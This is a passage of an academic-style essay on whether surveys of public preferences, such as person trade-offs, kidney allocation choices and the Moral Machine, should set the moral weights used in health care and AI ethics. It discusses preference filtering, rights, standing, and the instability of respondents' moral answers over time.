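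Chang starts with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority unpleasant, and somebody proposes to remove the minority. If the majority is large enough, its satisfaction may outweigh the minority's suffering. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that real hatred is never intense enough to produce this result. But as Chang points out, the hatred need not be intense if there are enough people who feel it. Let each of n people gain an amount of satisfaction s from a policy that costs its victims L in total. The policy increases total satisfaction whenever:

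n > L ÷ s

If L is 1,000 and s is 0.01, the policy passes this test when more than 100,000 mildly prejudiced people gain from it. Counting their satisfaction at a tenth of its value would only raise the threshold to a million. Chang concludes that such preferences must count for nothing.

The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this "laundering" preferences. He proposes filtering them before adding them up, and he thinks the reason for adding them up can also justify the filter. If we count everyone's preferences because everyone matters equally, we already have grounds to ignore a preference that some people should matter less. How much to filter out is still disputed.

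Harsanyi filters people's preferences in two ways. He first replaces the preferences shown in their behaviour with those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned with the greatest care. This resembles what Fishkin hopes to learn from deliberation. But someone might still enjoy another person's pain after calm thought, so Harsanyi also excludes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argues that our moral duties to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person, however great, cannot oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite.

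The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin excludes far more. He distinguishes personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people should get. His example is a law school that refuses black applicants. A white applicant may support the rule because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Kinder motives can also be external, such as taking special pleasure in the success of people like oneself.

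Dworkin objects to counting external preferences because they make a person's prospects depend on "the respect or affection" his fellow citizens have for him. Suppose two patients want the last hospital bed equally badly. If only their own wishes count, they are tied. If the wishes of ten onlookers who prefer the first patient also count, the first has 11 people's wishes in his favour and the second has one, although only two people need the bed. Dworkin called this a form of double counting.

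H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that ignoring the onlookers would be "undercounting", because they care about who gets the bed and Dworkin gives that concern no weight. Chang accepts that the charge of double counting is circular, since it holds only if the onlookers' wishes should not count. Chang still excludes external preferences from decisions about other people, because a theory based on equal concern for everyone gives no reason to satisfy a wish that expresses unequal concern.

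### Whether any survey would pass the filter

Under Dworkin's definition, a preference about how much priority other people should get is external. Respondents in the Australian person trade-off compared a programme treating other people's children with one treating other adults, and the researchers told them that both programmes had the same effects on carers and incomes. The better a survey removes respondents' own interests from the choice, the more clearly their answers are external. Dworkin's filter would therefore exclude all the answers, including those from respondents who wished everybody well.

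Harsanyi's theory has much the same consequence. He builds social welfare out of personal preferences and keeps people's impartial moral views separate. He at first counted a person's special concern for her family and friends as a personal preference, but later agreed with Dworkin that even this should be left out.

On this view, surveys of personal preferences would still be useful. The values that QALYs assign to states of health rest on such preferences, and so do the choices of people behind a veil of ignorance who want the best for themselves. These answers can help to measure how much a treatment benefits a patient, but not how much that benefit should count against someone else's.

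Someone who wants to use the other surveys could reply that the answers are judgements rather than wishes. The 18-year-old Australian who put 12-year-olds ahead of 55-year-olds may have wanted nothing for herself and just said what she thought was fair. A health service that uses her answer to choose the weight w in its sum does not count her satisfaction as a benefit, so it counts nobody's wishes twice.

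But popularity matters less for judgements than for wishes if we satisfy wishes because people have them and follow judgements because they are correct. A judgement's popularity is then at best indirect evidence that it is correct, so the objection about majorities and moral truth applies again. Dworkin's underlying worry also remains, since a homeless patient whose interests get a low weight in a survey is still worse off because other people think little of him.

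In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, such as adding up benefits to different patients, from social aggregation, which combines different people's opinions. Anyone who takes the weights for patients' interests from a survey is using social aggregation to decide how to do moral aggregation, and needs to justify doing so.

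A narrower filter might keep some of the survey results. The legal scholar Edwin Baker would exclude external preferences only when they deny that people have equal worth. This test would exclude a preference for executives if it came from a belief that homeless people matter less, but could allow a preference for children if it came from a belief that everyone deserves a fair chance of a long life. This seems the most promising compromise, but a choice experiment records which patient a respondent chose, not why. The York participants who wanted lower priority for smokers might have resented them, or might have thought it fair for people to bear the consequences of their own choices.

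Someone also has to decide which reasons are legitimate. Harsanyi admitted that he knew of no clear test for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, and thought that a good theory of the difference would be a major advance. Freedman and colleagues left some of this decision to the public by asking participants which attributes a kidney allocation policy ought to consider. This worked well for race, which most participants rejected, but the same procedure would have included race in a more racist society.

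### Rights that a vote cannot remove

Dworkin accepted that a ballot mixes personal and external preferences and that nobody can separate them afterwards. He did not expect governments to question voters about their motives. Instead, he proposed taking some decisions away from the majority by giving individuals rights, which he called "trumps", in areas where prejudice is likely to drive the vote.

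A right differs from a large weight. However much weight we give a healthy woman's life, a weighted sum could justify killing her for her organs if enough patients needed them. A right not to be killed removes this option before anyone adds anything up. The decision rule then has two stages:

1. Discard every option that violates someone's rights.
2. Choose the option with the highest weighted total from those that remain.

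Gabriel thought in 2020 that this might be difficult to build into AI systems that learn by maximising a numerical reward, because rights are hard to specify fully in advance and such systems tend to satisfy constraints only approximately.

If a patient has a right not to lose treatment because of her social status, it does not matter whether 51% or 99% of respondents would rank her last. Rule 9 of the German code treats personal features in a similar way. A right could also override some of the choices that Arora and colleagues recorded. Four fifths of their respondents gave the bed to a baby who would have a moderate disability rather than one who would have a severe disability. Disability rights campaigners opposed this kind of preference in the dispute over Oregon's health plan.

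Harris used two English cases to argue that the law already limits what surveys may decide. In 1884 a court refused to excuse two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten their cabin boy, even though this had saved three lives. More than a century later, judges allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker one would die, but only after a long and careful legal process. Harris thinks it naive to expect a website to settle such questions in advance for everyone on the road.

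Paulo and colleagues answer that laws can be unjust, and that parliaments change them, often because the public wants them to. A conflict between a survey and the law does not show which is wrong. They also note that the sailors were individuals in an emergency, whereas a regulator writes a general rule in advance. But they accept that new laws must respect constitutional rights, and that a society needs some way to dismiss a majority that wants cars to kill members of a particular minority first. They also worry about less obviously hateful votes, such as a population that is 70% elderly deciding that cars should save the elderly.

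However, rights rule out some weights without settling which of the others a hospital should use. Two patients may both have a right to equal consideration, but a hospital with one kidney can treat only one of them. It could respect that right by tossing a coin or by counting every year of life equally, and these rules often favour different patients. The public might reasonably have a say in choosing between rules that violate nobody's rights. People also disagree about which rights exist. If respondents have rejected a supposed right to equal treatment regardless of age, its defenders need to argue that the right exists in order to show that the majority may not decide.

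### Choosing whom to ask

Seth Baum argues that anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's values must first decide whose values to include (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them into one set (aggregation). Whether to force respondents to choose or offer them an equal-treatment option is a decision about measurement, and whether to use the mean or the median is one about aggregation. Baum illustrates measurement with the rate at which people discount future gains and losses. A review of 41 studies found annual rates from −6%, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. An AI system could therefore protect future generations or ignore them, depending on which study its designers used.

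Standing is the hardest of the three to leave to a survey, because researchers must decide whom to ask before they can run one. Suppose a town of 60 adults and 40 teenagers wants to know whether teenagers should have a say. The adults oppose it by 35 to 25 and all the teenagers are in favour, so a survey of adults alone would find a majority against, while a survey of everyone would find 65 to 35 in favour.

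| Who votes | For including teenagers | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Adults only | 25 | 35 |
| Everyone | 65 | 35 |

Each electorate votes to keep its membership unchanged. Baum's real example is women's suffrage, where the men who already had the vote decided whether to extend it to women.

Someone who wants a particular result can manipulate whose values are counted or how they are measured. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes an extreme case in which a person kills everyone who disagrees with him, and an AI system designed to follow the values of everyone alive then adopts his. The system's instructions might include nothing against the killings. Less drastically, designers could include only their allies or ask loaded questions. Baum concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard for judging such manipulation, which cannot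 come from the values that people may have manipulated.

Defenders of surveys can point out that democracies have the same problem. No vote chose the first electorate, yet elections have authority. People have also found good reasons to correct unfair boundaries, above all the idea that those affected by a decision should have a say in it. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the problem makes voting worthless. But that idea is a moral principle, and it was a good reason to let women vote even before most men agreed. Designers who reject surveys and program in a moral theory must still decide whether future people or AI systems count, and Baum thinks this can matter more than whether they use a survey.

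The principle is also hard to apply to those who cannot answer. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, though Baum thinks excluding children may do limited harm because their parents care about them. Future people have no such defenders and may vastly outnumber everyone now alive. Cows can show that they are in pain, but they have no opinion on how much that pain should count against the price of milk. Baum suggests appointing proxies to try to describe what those who cannot answer would want. But someone would have to choose the proxies, and a farmer and an animal rights campaigner would probably give very different accounts of what a cow wants.

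AI systems add another problem because they can be copied. If a system deserved a vote and its owner made a million copies, the copies could outvote a city. Baum thinks it might be unjust to exclude the copies just because there are so many, and compares this to white South Africans denying the vote to the black majority.

Part of this difficulty comes from assuming that standing only means having one's views counted. The Australian researchers counted infants' interests without asking infants anything, and a society could protect animals or AI systems in the same way. That avoids the flood of votes, but other people must still decide how much those interests count.

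### Animals and AI systems

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed a sample of American adults chosen to resemble the population for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They used "subjective experience" to mean having a point of view of one's own, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain. Of the adults surveyed, 765 answered a question about whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake.

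| Group | Strongly agreed | Agreed strongly or somewhat |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 88% | 96% |
| The environment | 73% | 91% |
| Animals | 73% | 91% |
| Business corporations and organisations | 17% | 49% |
| AI systems with subjective experience | 16% | 43% |
| AI systems without subjective experience | 7% | 22% |

These percentages are not weights, so dividing 73 by 88 does not show that an animal's pain should count for 83% as much as a human's. Respondents did not have to choose between humans and animals, and someone could strongly agree that society should protect both while thinking that one child matters more than a thousand chickens. The word "animals" also covers everything from chimpanzees to ants.

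The answers also don't closely follow a group's ability to suffer. The environment did as well as animals, although rivers feel nothing, and corporations did slightly better than AI systems that, by definition, have experiences. Some respondents may have valued things other than experience, and some may have overlooked the words "for their own sake". Others may have found it hard to take the idea of a feeling machine seriously, since the typical respondent put the chance that one already existed at about 5%.

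The wording may also have affected the answers. When Dreksler and colleagues asked part of the sample to assume they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience, 49% agreed that people should respect it and treat it the same as other people. Only 43% of the larger group supported protecting its welfare, which is a less demanding standard. The researchers warn that people who have thought little about a subject may give unstable answers, and public exposure to AI has grown a great deal since 2024.

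Whether a particular AI system has experiences is a question of fact, so no survey result could settle it. Respondents seem to have recognised this. 78% said the views of technical AI experts would be very or extremely important in finding out, while 45% said the same of the public's views.

The figures have more modest uses. A legislator could take them as evidence that a law protecting animals would have wide support in principle, though not that voters would accept higher food prices to pay for it. They would also undermine a designer's claim that giving animals no weight follows public opinion. But torturing a dog would still be unacceptable even if 91% of respondents had rejected protection for animals.

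The gap between animals and AI systems is useful for reflective equilibrium. Someone who thinks animals deserve protection because they can suffer has to explain why an AI system that could suffer would not. She might decide that being alive matters in its own right, or that she had favoured what was familiar. She might also be afraid of such systems. In the survey, 59% of respondents thought that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it. Such a danger could be a good reason not to build them, but it would not show that their suffering matters less.

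## Whether respondents have a settled view to be found

Most people have thought more about children, illness and old age than about machines that might have feelings. Anyone who wants the public's choices to set the weights assumes that this thinking has left each respondent with a preference that a good question can measure. People who trust the principles respondents state assume the same, and disagree only about which question to ask.

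Researchers can check whether a respondent has a settled view by questioning her in two ways, or in the same way on different days. If her answers conflict, there are three main explanations. She may have a single preference that one of the questions measured badly. She may have two real attitudes, one to general rules and one to particular cases. Or she may have had no view until somebody asked, and then formed one from whatever came to mind.

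| Explanation | When a rule and a choice conflict | When researchers repeat a question |
|---|---|---|
| One preference, badly measured | Conflicts are most common among careless or confused people | Answers scatter around the same view, however long the gap |
| Two real attitudes | Careful people show conflicts too, and can explain them | Both the rule and the choices stay the same |
| A view formed on the spot | Earlier questions and small changes of wording alter the answers | Answers change, and more so on hard questions |

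Measurement error also changes more answers on hard questions, because a small slip can reverse a choice between two patients who seem almost equal. Instability on hard questions therefore fits both the first explanation and the third.

### The same Australians, asked two ways

Peasgood and colleagues asked every respondent in their Australian survey both kinds of question. Each person first completed seven trade-offs between patients of different ages. Two were about living two or five years longer, three were about avoiding pain, distress or trouble with walking, and two tested consistency. Later, respondents chose the general rule closest to their view.

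The researchers base their main results on the half of the sample who had an equal-treatment option. On average, these respondents gave patients aged four to 24 a weight of about 1 to 1.3 relative to adults of 40 or 55. For example, a 10-year-old had a weight of 1.14 relative to a 40-year-old when the treatment would extend life by five years. One-month-olds and two-year-olds had weights below 1 for life extension, meaning that respondents put adults ahead of them. But even the youngest children had weights of at least 1.2 when the treatment would spare them pain.

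The rules that the full sample chose look quite different:

| Type of care | Children first | Adults first | Same priority at any age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends life | 32.7% | 12.2% | 55.1% |
| Improves quality of life for a time | 24.3% | 12.1% | 63.5% |

Few respondents favoured children only slightly, although the average weight was a little above 1. When the choice was about two more years of life, 45% of respondents who were offered an equal-treatment option favoured the younger group, 28% favoured the adults and 27% favoured neither. Some respondents on each side would have treated one patient of their preferred age before 100 of the other.

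Over 46% of the trade-off answers diverged from the rule that the same person chose, and for quality of life more than half did. Much of this divergence can be inferred from the totals. Nearly 64% of the sample wanted equal priority for quality of life, yet only 24% to 28% of respondents who were offered the equal-treatment option used it on any one question. Even if everyone who declined to rank the patients also chose the equal rule, at least 35 in every 100 people must have endorsed equality and then ranked the patients by age.

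Peasgood and colleagues doubt that careless answers explain the divergence. They would expect carelessness to vary with education, age or being born overseas, and none of these predicted who would diverge. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a well-educated person can also click through a survey without thinking. Over 93% of respondents said the trade-offs were easy or reasonably easy to understand, which is evidence against confusion, although people may not notice when they have misunderstood. Only parents whose children had never been seriously ill diverged less, and only on quality of life.

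### Whether one answer follows from two others

A respondent's trade-offs can also conflict with each other. If someone has exact weights in mind, it should be possible to infer one of their answers from two others, as Dolan and Tsuchiya describe in *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*. Peasgood and colleagues tested this with what they call a chaining test, using the two extra questions to link the younger and older patients through a third age.

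Suppose a respondent thinks that treating 80 14-year-olds is worth the same as treating 100 four-year-olds. She also thinks that treating 50 14-year-olds is worth the same as treating 100 40-year-olds. The first answer gives a four-year-old a weight of 0.8 relative to a 14-year-old, and the second gives a 14-year-old a weight of 2 relative to a 40-year-old. Together they imply:

weight of a four-year-old relative to a 40-year-old = 0.8 × 2 = 1.6

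She should therefore consider 62.5 four-year-olds equivalent to 100 forty-year-olds. The researchers then checked her direct comparison of those two ages. She passed if her answer favoured the same group and came within 20 patients of the predicted number.

Among respondents with the equal-treatment option, 55% passed, compared with 43.4% of those who had to choose. The test allows a wide margin, so these rates are low for a method that produces weights to two decimal places.

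A respondent can fail the test without being confused. Peasgood and colleagues give the example of someone who answers 50 against 100 in all three comparisons. Her first two answers each imply a weight of 2, so the third should imply a weight of 4, or 25 children against 100 adults. She answers 50, so she fails by 25. But she may simply favour the younger patients up to a limit of two to one, which is a clear policy that no set of fixed weights on ages can express.

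Passing doesn't always show that a respondent has exact weights either. Anyone who answers "no preference" three times passes automatically, because 1 × 1 = 1. This could account for much of the difference between the two halves of the sample. In the interviews, four of the 19 people with the equal-treatment option used it every time. If the same share of the online respondents did so, the pass rate among the rest would be (55 − 21) ÷ 79, or about 43%, the same as in the forced-choice half. Nineteen interviews are a weak basis for that estimate, but it suggests that the option may have let people who refuse to rank patients do so consistently, without making anyone's weights more exact.

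### What forcing a choice did to the rules

Removing the equal-treatment option made respondents at least 1.8 times as likely to put one age group first and led to more conflicts between trade-offs and rules. Neither result is surprising, since people who wanted to treat both groups equally could no longer say so.

A less expected effect appeared later in the survey, when everyone answered the same questions about general rules. People who had been forced to choose between patients were more likely to endorse a rule that gave one age group priority, with some favoring children and others adults. The researchers had assigned people to the two versions at random, so the earlier questions probably caused the difference.

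This is hard to explain if people come to the survey with a firm principle and simply report it. Some may have adjusted their rule to look consistent with the choices they had just made. Others may have realised, after choosing between patients several times, that they did think age mattered. Either way, the rule they stated depended partly on the questions that came before it.

### Four reasons for the conflict

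Peasgood and colleagues suggest four reasons why the trade-offs and rules diverged:

- "Children" and "adults" are too broad to capture some people's views.
- A general statement may not make people think about hard decisions, whereas a choice between specific groups does.
- A general statement leaves out facts that the trade-offs hold constant, such as costs and the effects on carers. A respondent who thinks these matter may feel that equality is the safer answer.
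- A trade-off suggests that respondents ought to choose, even if they had no clear preference beforehand.

If the categories are too broad, or the general statement leaves out too much, a person's answers to the general question and to the trade-offs can both be sincere and only appear to conflict. The trade-offs are a better guide to people's views than general statements if the general statements fail to make people think, but a worse one if the trade-offs push people into choosing.

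The interviews give some evidence about which of these matters most. When a participant's trade-offs seemed to conflict with their rule, the interviewer asked why. According to De Silva and colleagues, most participants blamed the broad categories, though some had been thinking about access to Medicare or its funding.

The survey results partly support what participants said about the categories. Babies had lower weights than adults for living longer, so a respondent who favoured some children but not others could reasonably conclude that children in general should have no priority. This explanation fits the results for pain less well, because children of every age had weights above 1. If a respondent put both babies and teenagers in pain ahead of adults, and then chose equality for quality of life, it is harder to say which children she had in mind as the exception.

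We should also treat the explanations with some caution, because participants gave them after an interviewer had pointed out an apparent conflict, and people in that position tend to look for a way to make both answers sound reasonable. The interviewers tried to reduce the pressure by mentioning that other people had answered in the same way, but this may also have made participants less likely to say that they had changed their minds or had not really known what they thought.

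General questions can hide conflicts that a choice would expose. *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care?*, a German survey, notes that people answering abstract questions could say that children should come before everyone else and that the elderly should too. They couldn't hold to both answers when choosing between a child and a pensioner. The survey also raises the possibility that people answer direct questions about age in the way they think sounds best.

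### Reading people's choices back to them

Another way to test whether a choice reflects a policy the respondent holds is to tell her what policy it seems to imply and ask if she agrees. Shah, Chapman and colleagues (2015), in *Do respondents completing abstract, hypothetical priority-setting exercises agree with the policy implications*, did this with an online sample of 300 British adults and two discussion groups in London.

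Respondents chose between two groups of patients in a series of cases. In one case, the health service could give a smaller improvement in quality of life to patients who were worse off or a larger one to patients who were better off. The researchers took choosing the worse-off group to mean that the health service should give priority to the very ill, and choosing the better-off group to mean that it should give priority to larger health gains. They then showed each respondent both statements, told her which one her choice seemed to support, and asked if they had understood her correctly.

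| What the choice was taken to show | Agreed | Disagreed | "It depends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to favour the very ill or larger gains | 63.0% | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Whether to favour people who will soon die or larger gains | 64.7% | 8.0% | 27.3% |
| Whether age should matter | 55.3% | 20.7% | 24.0% |

Of the 300 respondents, 86 agreed with the researchers on all three points and only three disagreed on all three. Each point had majority agreement on its own (63.0%, 64.7% and 55.3%), but far fewer people would be expected to agree on all three. If agreement on one point were unrelated to agreement on the others, we would multiply those shares and expect about 23%, or 68 people, which is somewhat fewer than the 86 who did.

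The last row is also a poor test. The researchers tested views on age with two cases that differed only in how long the patients would have lived if healthy, 40 years in one and five in the other. Respondents who chose the same way in both were told that they seemed to think age should not matter. But the cases never mentioned age, and when the discussion groups worked through them, only one of the 18 participants appeared to notice that the patients in the two cases must have been different ages. Most respondents probably did not know that their choices would be taken as views about age.

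The first two rows are more informative, and there the number of people who said "it depends" matters more than the number who disagreed. Some wanted to know what "very ill" meant, or how soon "soon" was. Others objected that every case is different. Someone who would give six more months to patients with a year to live, rather than another year to patients with three years to live, has not committed herself to a general policy of favouring the dying. She might choose differently if the first group would gain only four months.

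Even these agreement rates may be too high. The researchers had told participants what they seemed to believe, and Shah and colleagues accept that some may have agreed just to be obliging. In the discussion groups, where it was easier to object, participants disagreed more often. Several said the health service should put the very ill first, although they had just chosen not to treat the sicker patients.

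The online respondents answered every case twice, once with a forced choice and once with the option of splitting the money evenly. When they had that option, an even split was always the most popular answer, chosen by between 52% and 83%. Its lead was largest in the simplest case, where one group would gain ten years of life and the other five. When respondents had to choose one group, 80% picked the one that would gain ten years, but only 14% gave that group all the money when they could split it.

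Yet on average, only 2% of respondents switched sides, choosing one group when forced and giving all the money to the other when they had three options. If people had made up each answer on the spot, we would expect many more reversals, although the two versions of each question were similar enough that some respondents may have remembered their earlier answer. The results are what we would expect if people had a real but slight leaning that decides a forced choice but that they would rather not act on when they have another option.

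A change in presentation had a larger effect. Shah and colleagues first presented two of the cases with diagrams and percentages, then described the same patients in everyday language and added their ages. In the first case, 67% of respondents chose the same group both times, and in the second, 75% did. Given how popular each option was, we would expect matches of about 54% and 52% if the two answers were unrelated. The answers were therefore related, but not very closely in the first case. Learning the patients' ages gave some respondents a good reason to change their minds, but only if they thought age mattered.

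### Principles, policies and patients

When people agree with a choice but not with the policy it seems to imply, we might conclude that they are confused. Baker, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Public values and plurality in health priority setting*, offer a way to make sense of such answers. They distinguish three levels at which a person can have a view:

1. Principles are general claims about how to share health care, for example that everyone's health matters equally.
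2. Policies are working rules, such as a limit on what the health service will pay for a year of life.
3. At the level of patients, people choose between particular groups when there is not enough money to treat both.

The idea comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that judges can agree on a sentence while disagreeing about the purpose of punishment. He calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. People can also share a principle but disagree about a case. Two people may agree that help should go to those who suffer most, yet choose different patients because one thinks children cope badly with illness and the other thinks adults do. Both opinions came up in the Australian interviews.

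Under the framework, one person can also treat levels differently without contradicting herself. She may think everyone's health matters equally, oppose a rule that ranks patients by age, and still treat a 12-year-old before a 55-year-old when she can treat only one. A rule has effects that a single choice does not. Every elderly person learns from it how she ranks, officials may apply it to cases nobody foresaw, and it sets a precedent. One participant in Shah and colleagues' discussion groups opposed using age because officials might go on to discriminate on other grounds, and called it "a bit of a slippery slope". Another would have liked age not to matter "in an ideal world", but thought that if there were only one pill, it should go to a 19-year-old. Most people who would save children in Bigman and Gray's forced choices but wanted cars to ignore age may have reasoned in one of these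 ways.

A Dutch survey provides evidence on how often people's choices differ from their principles. In *Who should receive treatment?*, Reckers-Droog, van Exel and Brouwer (2018) used 261 adults' responses to statements about health care to match each person to one of three outlooks. Nearly 65% matched "Equal right to healthcare", which holds that need alone should determine priority. The respondents then advised policymakers on four choices, each with the option of expressing no preference. About 76% of the sample favoured one side at least once.

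The totals exaggerate how often people professed equality and then abandoned it. One of the four choices was between improving patients' quality of life and extending their lives, and someone who believes in equal rights can prefer either without ranking anyone. The choice between children and people over 70 is a better test. Of the about 168 people who held the egalitarian outlook, 64 (38%) favoured one age group. The other 62% declined to choose, as their principle required.

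People's choices were less consistent with a second outlook, which accepts that medicine should have limits but rejects priority by age. Of its 59 or so supporters, 42 favoured one age group over the other, and nearly everyone in the survey who made that choice favoured the children. But people were assigned to outlooks only roughly, using four statements for each outlook and two more to break ties, so some of these supporters may never have held the principle very firmly.

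One respondent who declined to choose between the age groups reported "a preference for treating children" but said that the patients' age "should not matter". The respondent had two attitudes and clearly knew which one should govern a public decision. A researcher who had forced a choice would have recorded only the preference that the respondent wanted to set aside.

Not every conflict between a principle and a choice should be put down to their being at different levels, because then nothing could count as a mistake. Baker and colleagues propose showing people the tension and helping them reach a reflective equilibrium. People who really have two attitudes should be able to say why a rule differs from a single case, while those who had not considered the trade-offs a principle involves may give it up. In earlier research by the same team, the most common outlook on expensive drugs for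 dying patients took no account of limited funds.

The framework does not determine which level to follow. Baker and colleagues say it cannot establish whether policymakers should prefer the most widely shared view or the most coherent one. They designed it to show where people agree and disagree, and illustrated it with invented patterns of answers because researchers rarely collect views at all three levels from the same people.

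### The same patients on another day

If people have real attitudes at each level, they should answer the same question the same way a week later. Most surveys cannot show whether they do, because researchers question each respondent only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people up to ten times over two weeks which of two patients should get a kidney.

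Thirty people took part in the first study and 82 in the second. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers designed three of these six so that almost everyone would agree, and three so that people would disagree. They shuffled the order of the patients and their attributes to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

In one of the contested pairs from the second study, the patients were as follows:

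| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Hours of work a week after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Patient A won 52.9% of the time. The researchers measured each person's stability as the share of times that person gave their more frequent, or usual, answer. Average stability was 86.4% for this pair, and 85.8% and 87.9% for the other two contested pairs in the second study. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer in about 10% to 18% of responses to contested pairs. On the easy pairs in the second study, they gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time.

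The results for the easy pairs show that participants were paying attention, so carelessness cannot explain much of the instability. Their answers on the contested pairs were not random either. Someone who answered 20 times at random would give their more common answer about 59% of the time, far less than the observed 86%.

Still, these percentages make people look steadier than a single survey would find them. Suppose a respondent chooses patient A 86% of the time, with nothing connecting one answer to the next. The chance that two of her answers differ is:

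2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24

If a researcher asked her the same question twice, her answers would differ almost one time in four. Boerstler and colleagues mention a similar result from outside medicine. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, between 8% and 20% of participants changed their answer.

People changed their answers more often when they thought the patients were closely matched, and when they took longer to answer. In the second study, participants were asked after each choice to confirm which patient would get the kidney. They went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time, so few of the changes between sessions can have been misclicks.

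### Noise, drift and shortcuts

A larger study from the same research group, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same instability and looked more closely at its causes. Participants compared kidney patients who differed in eight ways, including dependent children, past violent crimes and years of life to gain. They completed up to five sessions of 60 pairs, with six pairs repeated twice in each session. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Another 823 passed the checks but dropped out sooner, so those who remained may have been unusually conscientious, and the wider public's answers may be less stable than theirs.

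On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight attributes favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the attributes were evenly divided. People whose choices depended on many attributes were also less consistent than those who relied on a few.

The researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and checked how often two of her models would pick the same patient. Since two models can agree by luck, they adjusted for this:

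model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models picked the same patient 85% of the time, and chance alone would produce 50%, the score would be 0.35 ÷ 0.5, or 0.7. A score of 1 means the models always agree.

This score helps separate random error from real change. If someone has a fixed preference and merely makes mistakes, her models from the first and fifth sessions should agree as well as those from the first and second. Keswani and colleagues found instead that the models agreed less as the gap between sessions grew. So at least some people had changed how they decided, within about two weeks and without any new information from the researchers.

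Some participants used fewer attributes as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or because they were bored and wanted a quicker way to get through 60 pairs. Other people's choices varied without any clear pattern, perhaps because of mood or tiredness. We cannot tell from the choices alone which explanation is right, and Keswani and colleagues regard this as a basic weakness of the method.

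The reason a participant's answers change matters to anyone who wants a machine to follow people's preferences. If she has thought again and reached a better view, the machine should follow her later answers. If she got bored and took a shortcut, it should follow her earlier ones. If her answers vary at random, an average may be best. Keswani and colleagues also consider the possibility that the machine should follow none of her answers.

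Instability also makes people harder to predict. When a participant's answers and model were both unstable, the model's error rate was 5% to 16% higher than for stable participants. For these participants, a model trained on the first session also became less accurate over time. A voting system built from individual models, like the one based on the Moral Machine, would represent some voters by views they no longer held.

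### How well each explanation fits

Measurement error explains part of this. People make mistakes, and vague wording led some of Shah and colleagues' respondents to reject statements they might otherwise have accepted. But there is little sign that conflicts between rules and choices are concentrated among people who answered carelessly, as we would expect if error were the only cause. Error also does not explain why models of the same person agree less as time passes, or why a series of forced choices changed the rules that Australians endorsed.

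The idea that people have two real attitudes is a better fit for conflicts between rules and choices. It fits the Dutch egalitarians, the respondents who said "it depends", and the many people who would save a child but not write age into a policy. It fits the other evidence less well. A person with a real attitude to particular cases should choose the same kidney patient on different days, but on contested pairs people often did not. We know even less about whether rules stay the same, because none of the studies described here asked people for a general rule on several different days. Boerstler and colleagues cite evidence that answers to a standard questionnaire about general moral values also change from one sitting to the next. People who prefer professed principles because choices are unreliable have not yet shown that principles are more reliable.

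People seem to have firm views about clear cases and a leaning in many others, and to make up the rest when a researcher asks for more detail than they have. They don't invent all their views when asked, though. People who did would not give the same answer 99% of the time on easy pairs, or return to their usual choice in about six out of seven responses to a hard one. Very few of Shah and colleagues' respondents switched from one group to the other. If people make up only the details, that would explain why they are more consistent about which group they favour than about how much they favour it. Many know that they would put a teenager ahead of a 55-year-old, but far fewer know whether one teenager is worth 1.2 or 1.6 adults. Nearly half of the respondents failed the chaining test even when they could treat both groups equally.

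On this account, the answer for many respondents is a range. Suppose someone is sure that a teenager should have at least the same weight as an adult and at most 1.5 times as much, but has no opinion about where in that range the right figure lies. She could answer 1.1 on Monday and 1.4 on Friday without making a mistake or changing her mind, because the question requires a number and both are within her range. *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) examines the same problem in measuring how well off people are. It shows that when preferences are incomplete, any method that produces a complete ranking has to settle the undecided comparisons, and that doing so is a moral choice. A researcher who takes the midpoint of a respondent's range, or codes "no preference" as a weight of 1, makes this kind of choice for the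 respondent.

Averages can be steadier than the people behind them. If 60% of respondents favour patient A and everyone gives the opposite of her real preference 14% of the time, the survey will record:

0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14 = 0.572

Patient A still wins, with 57% instead of 60%. *A person trade-off study to estimate age-related weights for health gains*, a British survey by Petrou and colleagues, tested whether preferences were stable and found no discernible effect on its overall results. Boerstler and colleagues did not examine whether the group's overall verdict changed between sessions.

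A steady average is useful for learning which way the public leans, but it does not show that respondents have settled opinions. If the same wording influences how everyone fills the gaps in their views, averaging will not cancel out that influence. Repeating the survey with the same wording would then produce the same average, and different wording could produce another, equally steady one. In Shah and colleagues' study, describing the same patients in everyday language and stating their ages increased one majority from 60% to 70% and another from 57% to 67%.

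## Whether people rank age and parenthood or what these stand for

Some respondents in Shah and colleagues' study changed their choices after learning how old the patients were. They may have been responding to age itself, or to what it suggests about how long a patient has left to live, whether she works or whether anyone depends on her.

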